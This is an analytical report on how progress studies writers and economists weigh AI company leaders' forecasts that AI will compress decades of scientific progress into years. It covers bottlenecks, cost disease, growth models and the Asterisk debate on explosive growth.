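# Progress studies writers on whether AI will speed up science

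## The writers, the magazines and the claim they are judging

Progress studies, named in 2019, is a movement of writers, economists and researchers who ask why science, technology and living standards advance and how to speed up that progress. Its writers are now judging a forecast by several leaders of AI companies that AI will make science many times faster within about a decade. If it came true, the effect would be far larger than that of most reforms these writers have proposed. The most detailed version of the forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In this report, "lab optimists" means Amodei and those who share his view.

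### Where progress studies came from

The name "progress studies" comes from *We Need a New Science of Progress*, an article in The Atlantic by Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. Collison and Cowen (2019) complained that scholars study progress in scattered pieces. Psychologists test for talent, sociologists trace networks and economists measure innovation, but they seldom attend the same conferences or work on the same problems. Collison and Cowen wanted a field with a practical aim, closer to medicine than to biology, that would look for ways to speed up progress and press universities and funders to adopt them.

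The proposal grew out of a worry that progress had slowed. Cowen had argued in his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* that the United States was stuck on a technological plateau, and Baskin, in *Progress Studies*, an interview with Cowen, describes the new discipline as a response to that condition. Collison came to the worry through science, and he calls the 2019 article in some ways a sequel to one he wrote with the physicist Michael Nielsen. They compared the number of scientists and the money spent on them, which had grown enormously, with the importance of major discoveries as rated by scientists, which had not grown. If ten times as many researchers produce advances at the same rate, each produces a tenth as much as before. Such ratings are subjective, and scientists have had less time to see the importance of recent discoveries. Still, the comparison gave the movement its central puzzle,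 which is whether the remaining discoveries are harder to make or the institutions that fund and run science have got worse.

Collison and Cowen wrote mostly about institutions. They cited a finding that long-term grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biology, made promising scientists 96 percent more likely to produce breakthrough work. They also noted that in 1980 the US National Institutes of Health gave 12 times more money to scientists under 40 than to those over 50, but by 2019 it gave five times more to the older group. AI looks like the remedy if research needs ever more minds to keep up its pace, but if the trouble lies in grant committees and rules, the minds AI adds will be held up by them too.

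Many academics took offence at the article. Coyle (2019), a Cambridge economist, described "righteous indignation" from scholars who pointed to the large body of existing work, but she agreed that many crucial questions about economic progress remained open.

### An institute, a conference and two magazines

Jason Crawford, who had been writing about the history of technology since 2017, built much of the community that followed. His Roots of Progress Institute is a nonprofit that depends mostly on donations. Crawford (2025) writes in *2025 in review* that it grew in three years from "a guy and his blog". The institute runs an annual Progress Conference and a fellowship for writers, which had taken in 74 people by the end of 2025. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, spoke at the 2025 conference, as did Cowen and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. One of the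 fellows, Dean Ball, helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. People in the movement still disagree about AI. Crawford is optimistic, while Cowen expects it to add only a little to economic growth.

Works in Progress, a magazine founded in 2020, is close to the centre of the movement. Collison listed it among the responses to the 2019 article, and Stripe, the company he runs, later took on the magazine alongside its book imprint, Stripe Press. The magazine also co-hosted the 2025 conference, according to Crawford's *Links and short notes, 2025-03-03*. Its editor in chief, Sam Bowman, sits on the board of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at Cowen's university. The magazine says it covers new and underrated ideas to improve the world. Its listed subjects include medical research, metascience (the study of how science itself works), cities, transport and aesthetics. It doesn't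 list AI, but much of what it publishes about medicine is relevant to AI.

Asterisk is a San Francisco Bay Area magazine with roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about the dangers of advanced AI. A nonprofit publishes the magazine with money from donors, subscribers and Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Asterisk is not a progress studies magazine, but the effective altruism and progress studies circles overlap. Saloni Dattani, a founding editor of Works in Progress, advises Coefficient Giving, and the economist Matt Clancy, who took one side of an Asterisk debate about AI and growth, had earlier started a newsletter on progress studies.

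Neither magazine has an official position on AI. Asterisk attributes all views to its contributors, "especially where they contradict each other", and Works in Progress takes pitches from outside writers. An article in either is evidence of what its author thinks, not of the position of the magazine or the movement.

### Amodei's forecast and the limits he lists

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei predicted that AI would compress the progress human biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. He called this the "compressed 21st century". The 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to work alone on tasks that last days or weeks. It would direct laboratory equipment and people through a computer and run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human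 speed.

Amodei bases the tenfold figure on a view of how biology advances. He estimates that the field sees about one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He thinks the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from them. His favourite example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known of the underlying bacterial mechanism since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He infers that talent limits the rate of discovery more than laboratory time does, both from delays like this and from the fact that the same few people often make several of these discoveries. He also thinks that most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so a very large workforce could pursue many at once.

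He calls this a guess, and the CRISPR story supports it less than it seems to. We know only in hindsight that this neglected mechanism mattered and many others did not. Some of those 25 years also went into sequencing and experiments that researchers needed before they could see what CRISPR was useful for.

Amodei does not think that intelligence alone would transform the world in days, and he lists what would hold it back:

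- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and experiments often have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
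- People impose constraints, through laws, clinical trial requirements, habits and the behaviour of governments. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both worked, and regulation and misplaced fears, in his view, greatly reduced what came of them.
- Physical laws allow no exceptions.

In biology he thinks the first three matter most, and that human constraints enter later, in clinical trials. These limits are why he predicts no more than a tenfold speedup. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, but open to the idea that 1,000 years could fit into five or ten. He holds both views because he assumes that each round of experiments takes a fixed time but that any number of experiments can run at once. He also expects the limits to loosen as AI, for example, develops cell models that replace some animal experiments or helps to improve the trial system. His critics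 in and around progress studies would accept most of the limits he lists, but they disagree with him about how severe they are and how long they will last.

Economists call this sort of limit a bottleneck, meaning a step that holds back a whole process however fast the other steps become. Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. Computer scientists express the arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the time a project takes can go *s* times faster, and the rest cannot go faster, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI cut half of a drug's development time to nothing, the drug would arrive only twice as fast. A single project can go ten times faster only if at least nine-tenths of the time it takes can be shortened, even if AI reduces that part to nothing. Running many projects at once helps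 to some extent, because a decade can then yield more drugs even if each takes as long as before, but it does not help where one project depends on the result of another.

### What the company leaders said in 2026

Amodei has kept to his forecast. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that powerful AI did not yet exist. He was about 90 percent confident that it would arrive within ten years, and he had a 50/50 hunch that it would take only one to three. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* that he considered this failure the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own. A month later he again predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within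 next decade*, linked the prediction to Claude's discovery of a molecular machine that may represent a new gene-editing mechanism. His argument depends on discoveries of this type, but a single candidate is weak evidence of how quickly they will come.

Amodei made his boldest statement in November 2026, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* reports his prediction that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will all be "relics of the past" in under ten years. That is close to the date in his 2024 essay, which said an aggressive timeline would put his list of cures 7 to 12 years away, or 2036 at the latest. But the essay had more qualifications, allowing that some rare cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very difficult to reverse.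 Investor pitches tend not to be cautious, and he was more careful after the listing. "At this point, all we have are early results", he said in remarks quoted in Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, adding that experiments and clinical trials would still take time.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, talks in similar terms. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, reported his forecast of a "new golden era of discovery" after a turbulent transition of 10 to 15 years. By June, Nickson (2026), in *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*, was introducing him as someone who believes that AI will help cure every disease within a decade. Altman's best-known prediction, about fixing the climate and discovering "all of physics", comes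 from a 2024 essay. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes it when setting the three men's claims side by side. In November 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, forecast significant strides in biology and health within 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot.

The MIT group accepted the direction of these claims but called itself "cautiously ambivalent" about their size. It pointed out that scientists' use of AI models had been growing almost exponentially for over a decade, which makes the present look less like a sudden break. Early uses were also more modest than Amodei's forecast. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes AI agents working on the analysis, annotation and coordination that can stretch research projects into years. Removing those bottlenecks is valuable,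 but Amodei had insisted that he meant more than a tool for analysing data. He was describing a "virtual biologist" that also designs and runs experiments.

### Three questions under one forecast

People who argue about the compressed century are often answering different questions. One is whether AI makes discoveries faster, for which the evidence would be new tools, mechanisms and candidate drugs. Another is whether discoveries reach people faster, which depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, professions and public bodies. A third is whether measured economic growth rises.

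Amodei himself distinguishes discovery from diffusion. He told Patel that polio vaccines have existed for more than half a century, yet health workers are still trying to eradicate the disease in the most remote parts of Africa. He regards that as the hardest case, and expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, though "not infinitely fast". In the essay he guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. Good methods may not spread so easily. Collison and Cowen noted that productivity commonly varies by a factor of two or three among firms in the same sector, which suggests that many firms fail to adopt what their competitors already know.

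The usual measure for growth is total factor productivity, the part of economic output not explained by the amount of labour and capital used. If capital earns a third of national income, economists calculate productivity growth by subtracting one third of the growth of capital and two thirds of the growth of labour from the growth of output. If output and capital each grow by 3 percent and labour grows by 1.5 percent, capital and labour each account for one percentage point of output growth, and the remaining point is growth in total factor productivity. Many treat this remainder as a measure of technology, although it also reflects better management and errors in the data.

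A major medical advance may barely show up in economic growth figures. National accounts record roughly what people pay for a drug, and a cheap cure can be worth far more than its price to the person it saves. It may even lower recorded spending if it ends years of costly treatment. Growth can also rise without any new science, because AI does existing office work at lower cost. Amodei was less confident about economic growth than about invention because he thought the economy involves more human constraints. He mentioned growth of 20 percent a year only as a "dream scenario" for the developing world. In February 2026, however, he told Patel that the economy as a whole might grow by 10 to 20 percent a year.

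## Jason Crawford and Tyler Cowen on how much AI will change

In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, an essay from chapter 8 of his 2025 book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, Jason Crawford also thinks AI could bring growth of 10 percent a year or more, but he allows far more time for it than Amodei does. He divides history into three ages, in which people produced things with stone tools, by farming and with engines. World output grew by less than a hundredth of a percent a year in the stone age, by a fraction of a percent in the agricultural age and by single digits in the industrial age. If the pattern continues, a fourth age would bring sustained double-digit growth. At 10 percent a year, the world economy would double in about seven years. Crawford thinks AI is the technology most likely to start this fourth age. However, three ages are very few to base a trend on, and the pattern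 doesn't show when the next one would begin.

### Crawford's fourth age

Crawford thinks AI can change the world without superintelligence because it can already do many kinds of mental work and keeps getting better at them, just as engines changed the world without taking over every job a horse did. Americans use about 10 kilowatts of energy each, a hundred times what a labourer's muscles supply, so each of them has in effect a hundred servants working day and night. He takes a human brain to be equivalent to about a petaflop (a million billion calculations a second) and assumes that the stock of AI chips keeps doubling every ten months. On those figures, the United States would have the computing power for a hundred mental assistants per person in roughly 2037, though that date is for the hardware only.

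Crawford expects AI's most important effect to come through research. He follows an account of growth in which more researchers mean faster growth in total factor productivity, and AI would in effect add researchers. It would not need flashes of genius, because much invention has been trial and error. Edison's laboratory tried thousands of materials for the filament of the light bulb. Selman Waksman's process screened more than ten thousand strains of microbes to find streptomycin and other antibiotics, and Carl Bosch's company tested tens of thousands of materials as catalysts for fixing nitrogen. AI can already make literature searches, simulations and tests of algorithms cheap. But all three historical cases were bench work, which AI can't do without robotic laboratories, and Crawford expects those only "someday". Until then, AI can shorten the list of things to try, but people will still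 have to run the experiments.

In the long run, production might no longer need labour. Economists usually treat output as depending on technology, capital and labour, so if the number of workers stays the same, each added machine raises output by less than the one before. Without labour, output would be *A* × *K*, total factor productivity times capital. A shortage of workers would then no longer slow the accumulation of machines, and growth would speed up for as long as technology improved.

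Crawford expects the change to be slow. Farming spread at about a kilometre a year, and two centuries after the first steam engines, horses still pulled most ploughs and carriages. People begin each transition with the tools and habits of the previous age. Crawford also accepts Amodei's list of limits and concludes that transforming most sectors of the economy "will probably take decades".

### Faster models and a human who has to check them

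Some of Crawford's confidence came from the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In 2025 it found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months for six years. Crawford quoted METR's projection that in under a decade AI agents would do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

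Doubling every seven months now looks slow. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 11, and doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about 100. But the tasks are still largely software, and the horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, which is too low for most employers. In the 2025 study, requiring an 80% success rate cut the task length to a fifth.

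Crawford lets AI write code but not draft his essays, because he finds its prose too bland, as he explains in *Get your fine, handcrafted artisanal essays right here* (The Roots of Progress, 2026). *As we may vibe* (The Roots of Progress, March 2026) describes his six weeks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He had directed the AI in detail a year earlier, but now he said what he wanted and the agents built him a to-do app, a monitor for his websites and an arithmetic game for his daughter. He thinks that in a year or so teams of agents could do the work of a whole software firm, and that law, accounting, graphic design and consulting would follow. Agents would do in hours, for hundreds of dollars, what used to take weeks and cost tens of thousands.

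The same essay contains good evidence for the sceptics. The agents began each session with almost no memory of the last, which Crawford considers their biggest limitation. At first Claude did not write automated tests, a basic practice, and Crawford knew to insist on them because he had spent almost twenty years in the technology business. Once he had three or four agents running at once, checking their work and choosing the next steps took all his attention. His projects then moved only as fast as he could make decisions, though he still found that speed amazing.

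### The reforms he wants

Crawford (2026) still listed stagnation next to AI among his subjects in *What is happening in the world*, a May 2026 talk that he called off-the-cuff and not fact-checked. In *A playbook for the next century of progress*, chapter 11 of the same book, he calls for reforms in law, research and culture to address stagnation, including changes to what schools teach about industry.

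Some problems, such as cancer, need new science, but others persist because people stop themselves from solving them. Environmental impact statements for American federal projects once ran to under ten pages. They now average several hundred and take almost five years. Crawford relays a proposal to approve permits by default within about 90 days and focus on checking that builders obey the rules. He thinks officials at the nuclear regulator and at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines, face lopsided incentives. They get blamed when something they approved does harm, but not when they delay progress.

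He objects to the dominance of a few large federal funders in research. The National Institutes of Health received six times as many applications in 2024 as in 1970 but made only three times as many awards, and the success rate fell from 30–40 percent in the 1970s to around 20 percent. Planning and winning a grant can take two years, and the scientist then needs permission to change the aims of the work or buy equipment costing more than $25,000. Katalin Karikó, who later shared a Nobel Prize for mRNA technology, repeatedly failed to get grants for it.

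Crawford wants more funders and more kinds of research institute. He admires the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, where thirteen scientists have won nine Nobel Prizes. Its funding comes as one block, and its researchers can spend years on a hard question without publishing much. The Arc Institute in Palo Alto, which Collison co-founded, applies some of the same lessons and fully funds its investigators for renewable eight-year terms. Crawford also likes focused research organisations, which are nonprofits run like start-ups to produce one public good, such as an open dataset.

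None of this requires AI, but much of it affects how useful AI can be to science. A model that reads the literature in an afternoon saves little time if the grant to test its idea takes two years. In June 2026, Crawford shared on The Roots of Progress a paragraph on immigration he was adding to the chapter. Immigrants are about 14 percent of the American population but 43 percent of its scientists and engineers with doctorates. Crawford wants more visas for them. Someone who expected AI to make talent plentiful within a few years would have less reason to argue for this.

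### Cowen's half a percentage point

In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado asked in 2023 what would happen if AI changed everything except the economy. He examined four large industries. Land-use rules drive the cost of housing in big cities; permits, lawsuits and public opposition delay energy projects; politics holds back transport; and medicine adopts new methods very slowly. Computers and the internet had removed none of these obstacles, and he thought this explained why productivity stagnated in the smartphone era. He saw little reason to expect more from AI. He was sure it would disrupt the media, but the media make up perhaps 2 percent of world output. Dourado admitted that after watching a jerky clip over a dial-up modem, he had once decided that online video would never work. He wrote that he would have been right if he had predicted only that it would add little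 to growth.

Tyler Cowen, who has similar doubts, estimated that AI would raise annual economic growth by about half a percentage point. He gave the figure to Patel in an interview recorded at the 2024 Progress Conference and published in January 2025. He repeated it that February in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025), calling it "very much a guess". He is optimistic about the models themselves and trusts AI experts on what the technology can do, but he trusts the people who study diffusion on how long it will take to spread.

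Cowen's forecast had not changed by May 2026. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces the description of a talk he gave in New York on 21 May, which says "human bottlenecks" will hold growth to about 2.5 percent, up from 2. Mauldin (2026), in *The Future Arrives Unevenly*, quotes him from an investment conference that month, where he compared the coming change to the Industrial Revolution. Cowen also said there that, by one estimate, an extra half point of productivity growth would be enough to level off American public debt at about 124 percent of GDP. METR's time horizons rose from about an hour in early 2025 to as much as 27 hours in late 2026. That rise is consistent with Cowen's forecast if intelligence is not the scarce input, but then progress in the models alone can hardly count as evidence against the forecast.

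Cowen's main argument is cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a rising share of spending. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, and their pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Suppose half of all spending goes to sectors that use AI well and half to sectors that don't. If AI halves prices in the first group and people buy the same amounts as before, they spend 25 dollars there for every 50 in the slow sectors, whose share of spending has risen from half to two-thirds. Each further gain in the fast sectors then adds less to overall growth. Cowen arrives at a slow half of the American economy by adding government consumption (18 percent), health care (almost 20), education (6 or 7) and nonprofits. He calls the numbers guesses. The categories also overlap,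 since public schools belong to government and many hospitals are nonprofits, so the true share is probably somewhat lower.

Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers, and that AI could give every barbershop a thousand workers. He is right about the wage mechanism, at least where AI can do the work. Cowen answered that the idea is more general: when one input becomes plentiful, the others become the constraint. Some constraints are legal. If AI produced good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, Cowen argues, the pace of FDA approval would still determine how many drugs reached patients. Energy can also be a constraint, as can employees who hate AI.

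The people who work alongside AI may hold it back too. Cowen borrows the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The usual model multiplies together the quality of every step in a process. If five steps each work at 0.9 of the best possible standard, output is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If four of them become perfect and the fifth stays the same, output rises only to 0.9. Cowen's version is starker. He says that the worst performer sets the overall level, and that the worst performer will soon be the human. Most of the extra intelligence in each new model would then be wasted. Crawford, with his three or four agents, fits this well. But the argument applies only while a person is part of the process, and Cowen himself exempts calculations that a machine can do alone. METR's figures suggest that the range of work machines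 can do alone is growing, at least in software.

Cowen is also cautious because of history. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, though he expects AI to spread faster. Economic growth in North America has stayed close to 2 percent a year through enormous changes in technology, which he admits he can't fully explain. Patel countered that China grew at around 10 percent a year for decades. Cowen replied that China had started from about $200 a head, and that a poor country can copy what richer ones already do.

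Cowen also looked at markets, and in late 2024 interest rates and share prices seemed "startlingly normal" to him. Investors who expected to be much richer soon would want to save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates. Such evidence goes out of date quickly. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, published in September 2026, Yglesias (2026) took up Cowen's challenge to people worried about AI risk to make predictions that one could invest in. He wrote that their advice to him had been mostly bullish, and that tips such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia had paid off well. Those gains suggest that investors had underrated the demand for AI chips, but they are much weaker evidence about growth in the whole economy.

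### What half a point adds up to

An economy growing 2 percent a year multiplies its output by 2.21 over 40 years. At 2.5 percent, it multiplies its output by 2.69 and ends up about 22 percent larger. Growth at the ordinary 2 percent would take ten more years to close that gap, so on Cowen's forecast the economy would reach in 2066 the output it would otherwise have reached in 2076.

Other economists who reject the boldest predictions still expect more growth than Cowen does. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but they call 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), Coyle reports Anthropic's own growth scenarios as 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent. Cowen's forecast is close to the scenario the company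 calls modest. Coyle also credits the spread of broadband with about one percentage point of American growth in the late 1990s. That is twice what Cowen expects from AI, though he expects the half-point increase to last for decades.

The table calculates the result if each of the four rates held for 40 years. It is not a forecast, because Moll and Imas look only 10 to 15 years ahead and Crawford expects the transition itself to take decades.

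| Growth a year | Years to double | Output after 40 years (today = 1) | Compared with 2 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (long-run trend) | 35 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 2.5% (Cowen) | 28 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 4.5% (middle of Moll and Imas's baseline) | 16 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 10% (the least that Crawford's fourth age would bring) | 7 | 45 | 20 |

Cowen told Patel that his extra half point of annual growth would "transform the entire world" over 30 to 40 years. The effect on output alone does not support that claim. He pointed out that growth in the Industrial Revolution was typically only about 1.5 percent a year, and that the large gains came from compounding. But economies had barely grown before then. Over two centuries, growth of 1.5 percent multiplies output about twentyfold, while raising growth from 2 to 2.5 percent makes output about 2.7 times what it would otherwise have been.

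The claim makes more sense if GDP misses most of the change. According to Mauldin, Cowen said at the May conference that within 30 to 40 years most of what kills people today would no longer kill them, and that his listeners' children and grandchildren had a very strong chance of living to a hundred. Little of that would show up in GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) similarly argues that if AI research gave the average person several more decades of healthy life, that could matter more than AI's effect on growth.

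This makes Cowen consistent. But if so much of the benefit lies outside GDP, half a percentage point is a poor measure of how much AI will change. It is also weak evidence against the lab optimists, whose largest promises concern health. On health, Cowen differs from them mainly about speed. He expects a drug that might have taken 20 years to take 10, whereas a tenfold acceleration would cut that to two.

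### Patel's objection

Patel saw a contradiction in the views of Cowen and others in progress studies. They believe that better rules and research funding could raise growth quickly, so he asked how a billion or ten billion extra minds, as clever and conscientious as the best people, could make almost no difference.

Cowen replied that most inputs have diminishing returns, and that minds have to work with law, government and a supply of energy that grows slowly. He said new nuclear plants might take ten years or more and would provide only a "smidgen" of the energy Patel's vision needs. He was not even sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate, though he thought shrinking it could do great damage.

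The reply is logically sound. If slow approval holds up new drugs, faster approval brings more of them, while extra ideas only lengthen the queue. So a person can consistently expect a lot from reform and little from more minds. Reform even becomes more valuable as AI improves, because each obstacle holds up more ideas.

Many of the movement's reforms work by adding research time. Visas bring in scientists, and simpler grants let them spend fewer hours on applications. If extra research time is worth little, so are these reforms. Cowen can answer that raw intelligence was never scarce. He told Patel that IQ raises wages surprisingly little, and that very successful people combine eight or nine strengths, which is rare. That could explain why one exceptional immigrant matters more than a million clever programs. But the explanation works only if AI lacks the other strengths, and Cowen had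 already granted that AIs would be conscientious as well as smart.

Crawford treats the number of researchers as a key driver of productivity, while Cowen dismissed the population-based growth model of the Stanford economist Chad Jones as relying far too much on one factor. Yet Crawford's reforms would target the constraints that Cowen's forecast depends on. Cowen wrote that drug approval would be the limit "until the FDA gets its act together", so his forecast of half a point is partly a prediction about politics. He expects the politics to get harder. He told Patel that people who had raised their children for one kind of world would fight the arrival of another. Mauldin reports that when Cowen was asked at the May 2026 conference for his biggest concern, he named the political reaction of people disoriented by AI.

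## Asterisk's debates on whether bottlenecks will hold

In June 2023, before Patel asked how billions of extra minds could make so little difference, Asterisk published *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on the same question between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu. Besiroglu was then a researcher at MIT and associate director of Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. The two asked what would happen to the economy if AI could do most or all of the tasks people do now, including running companies and designing experiments.

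Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's annual rate, sustained for a decade or more. Clancy took that to be 20 percent a year, and ten years at that rate would bring as much growth as about 90 years at 2 percent. That is close to Amodei's compressed century, but for the whole economy rather than just biology. Both men expected AI to raise growth somewhat. Clancy wrote in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that the explosive forecast follows from fairly mainstream models, but he doubted that the models still work so far outside past experience.

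### More minds, more ideas, more minds

Besiroglu's argument starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. Programmers can all use Python without leaving less of it for each other, unlike tenants sharing an office. If an economy doubled its workers and capital, it could copy everything it has and produce twice as much with the same ideas. But it would also have twice the resources for research, and every worker could use the new ideas, so output would more than double.

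Besiroglu argues that for most of history, a richer economy supported more people, who had more ideas, so growth accelerated. It stopped accelerating because population can't grow by more than a few percent a year, however rich a country becomes. Electricity and computers didn't change this because neither could fully replace a person, but AI could. Firms can spend profits on chips to run digital workers, so the number of minds would again grow along with the economy.

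Clancy agreed that this was a fair account of the models and a reason not to rule out explosive growth. But he pointed out that technology has long been taking over mental work, from books that replaced face-to-face teaching to computers that replaced rooms of people doing sums. Like Cowen, he noted that American growth stayed near 2 percent throughout.

To explain why, he borrowed a model from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Invention consists of an enormous number of tasks, from forming theories to working out how to manufacture the result, and inventors can't skip any of them. Suppose machines take over half the tasks and do them instantly. If the people who used to do them leave, invention doesn't speed up, because the other half take as long as before. If they retrain and move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has twice the staff and takes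 half the time, so progress is twice as fast.

The same model can produce steady growth. Clancy assumes that invention keeps getting harder, with each task needing 1 percent more hours every year, while machines take over 1 percent of the tasks every year. This frees just enough workers to make up for the added difficulty. Growth explodes only if machines take over tasks much faster or take over all of them.

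Besiroglu thought this view treated bottlenecks as too rigid, because an economy short of human labour can partly compensate by using far more of everything else. He guessed that with three-quarters of tasks automated, ten times as many digital workers would raise output as much as doubling all human inputs, and a tenfold increase is modest for chips. He thought output could rise ten- or even a hundredfold even if AI never automated the last quarter of tasks.

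### How much three-quarters automation could bring

Clancy and Besiroglu disagree partly because they use the word "task" differently. Clancy means steps in invention, so automating half of them doubles the speed at which technology improves. Besiroglu means tasks in the whole economy, and automating those raises output. Leaving aside the feedback through new ideas, this is a one-time gain, and the growth rate depends on how quickly it arrives.

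Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of all tasks and does them without limit, while people move to the rest. If every task matters equally and people are equally good at all of them, output rises at most by the factor (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*)). Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. When *σ* is zero, extra input of one kind can't make up for a shortage of another at all, and when it is 1, the limit on output disappears. The formula follows from a production function in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). The table applies it to Besiroglu's case, with three-quarters of tasks automated.

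| Elasticity of substitution | Largest rise in output | Growth a year if it takes 15 years | Growth a year if it takes a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times | 10% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 7 times | 14% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 16 times | 20% | 2.8% |
| 0.6 | 32 times | 26% | 3.5% |

In the top row, the entire gain comes from people moving into the remaining quarter of the tasks. Besiroglu's tenfold to hundredfold increase requires an elasticity between about 0.4 and 0.7, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. But the time taken matters more than the elasticity, because a 16-fold rise in output is explosive growth over 15 years but hardly noticeable over a century.

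Besiroglu said that Clancy's argument required automation to take about a century. He expected no more than a few decades between having enough computing power to automate the first 20 percent of tasks and having enough for 90 percent. Based on the illustration alone, that may still be too slow, because a 16-fold rise over 30 years is just under 10 percent a year. Besiroglu would also need the feedback from new ideas, or full automation, which he thought very likely.

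### A billion little bottlenecks

Clancy expected a slow pace because "a billion little bottlenecks" would hold AI up, most of them invisible to anyone outside the trade concerned. Many jobs require physical work, and good robots may not come soon. Others leave few written records to train on, so an AI might have to learn them as slowly as an apprentice does. Crops take a season to grow, and clinical trials have to wait for diseases to progress. People may insist on human teachers, musicians and judges. Changing planning rules and professional licences would take years of democratic politics. And some intelligence goes into contests, such as advertising or patent disputes, where better AI on both sides leaves everyone about where they were.

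Besiroglu answered that a world putting a thousand times more thought into research would also find ways to wait less. Engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs at once, instead of launching one, watching it blow up and redesigning it for next year. They could plan experiments to yield more information and replace some with simulations. He thought the money at stake would create unusual pressure to remove or evade regulations. He added that, unfortunately, people whose labour had lost its value might also lose the political power to object.

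The rocket example is his best, but it works only where engineers can list the promising designs in advance. If the first explosion reveals a fault nobody had thought of, the dozens of others probably share it. Clancy called many of these replies speculative and said the argument about deregulation is partly circular, since it assumes an AI already powerful enough to justify changing the law. He said no single bottleneck had to hold, because different ones would slow different sectors. A sector without bottlenecks might progress explosively, but cost disease would then shrink its share of GDP.

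Clancy's last argument was about the debate itself. He doesn't think reasoning alone can forecast an economy transformed by AI, and he expects less from AI for the same reason. If reasoning could do that, intelligence would be a very powerful tool, and a technology with vastly more of it might well remake the world. Besiroglu ended by allowing any probability from 25 to 75 percent. Clancy proposed that they meet again once GDP per person had tripled, which would take 55 years at 2 percent growth and six years at 20 percent.

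### Weak links

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind Clancy's model, has since worked out a numerical version with Christopher Tonetti, his colleague at Stanford. They describe the economy as a chain of weak links, where output can't rise far above what the scarcest task allows. They calculate that unlimited free software, which is about 2 percent of GDP, would raise output by 2 percent or less. If all the mental work that could be done remotely, which they put at a third of GDP, were also unlimited and free, output would rise by just under a fifth. That calculation assumes displaced workers don't move into the remaining tasks. The gain would be larger if they did, as inventors do in Clancy's model.

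Jones and Tonetti then project growth, assuming that machines can take over steps in research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, a rate Cowen expects much sooner. If all machines improved as fast as computers have, growth would approach 10 percent by 2040 and become infinite just before 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and the numbers have changed between versions. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which argues that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040, quotes 13 percent for the fast case.

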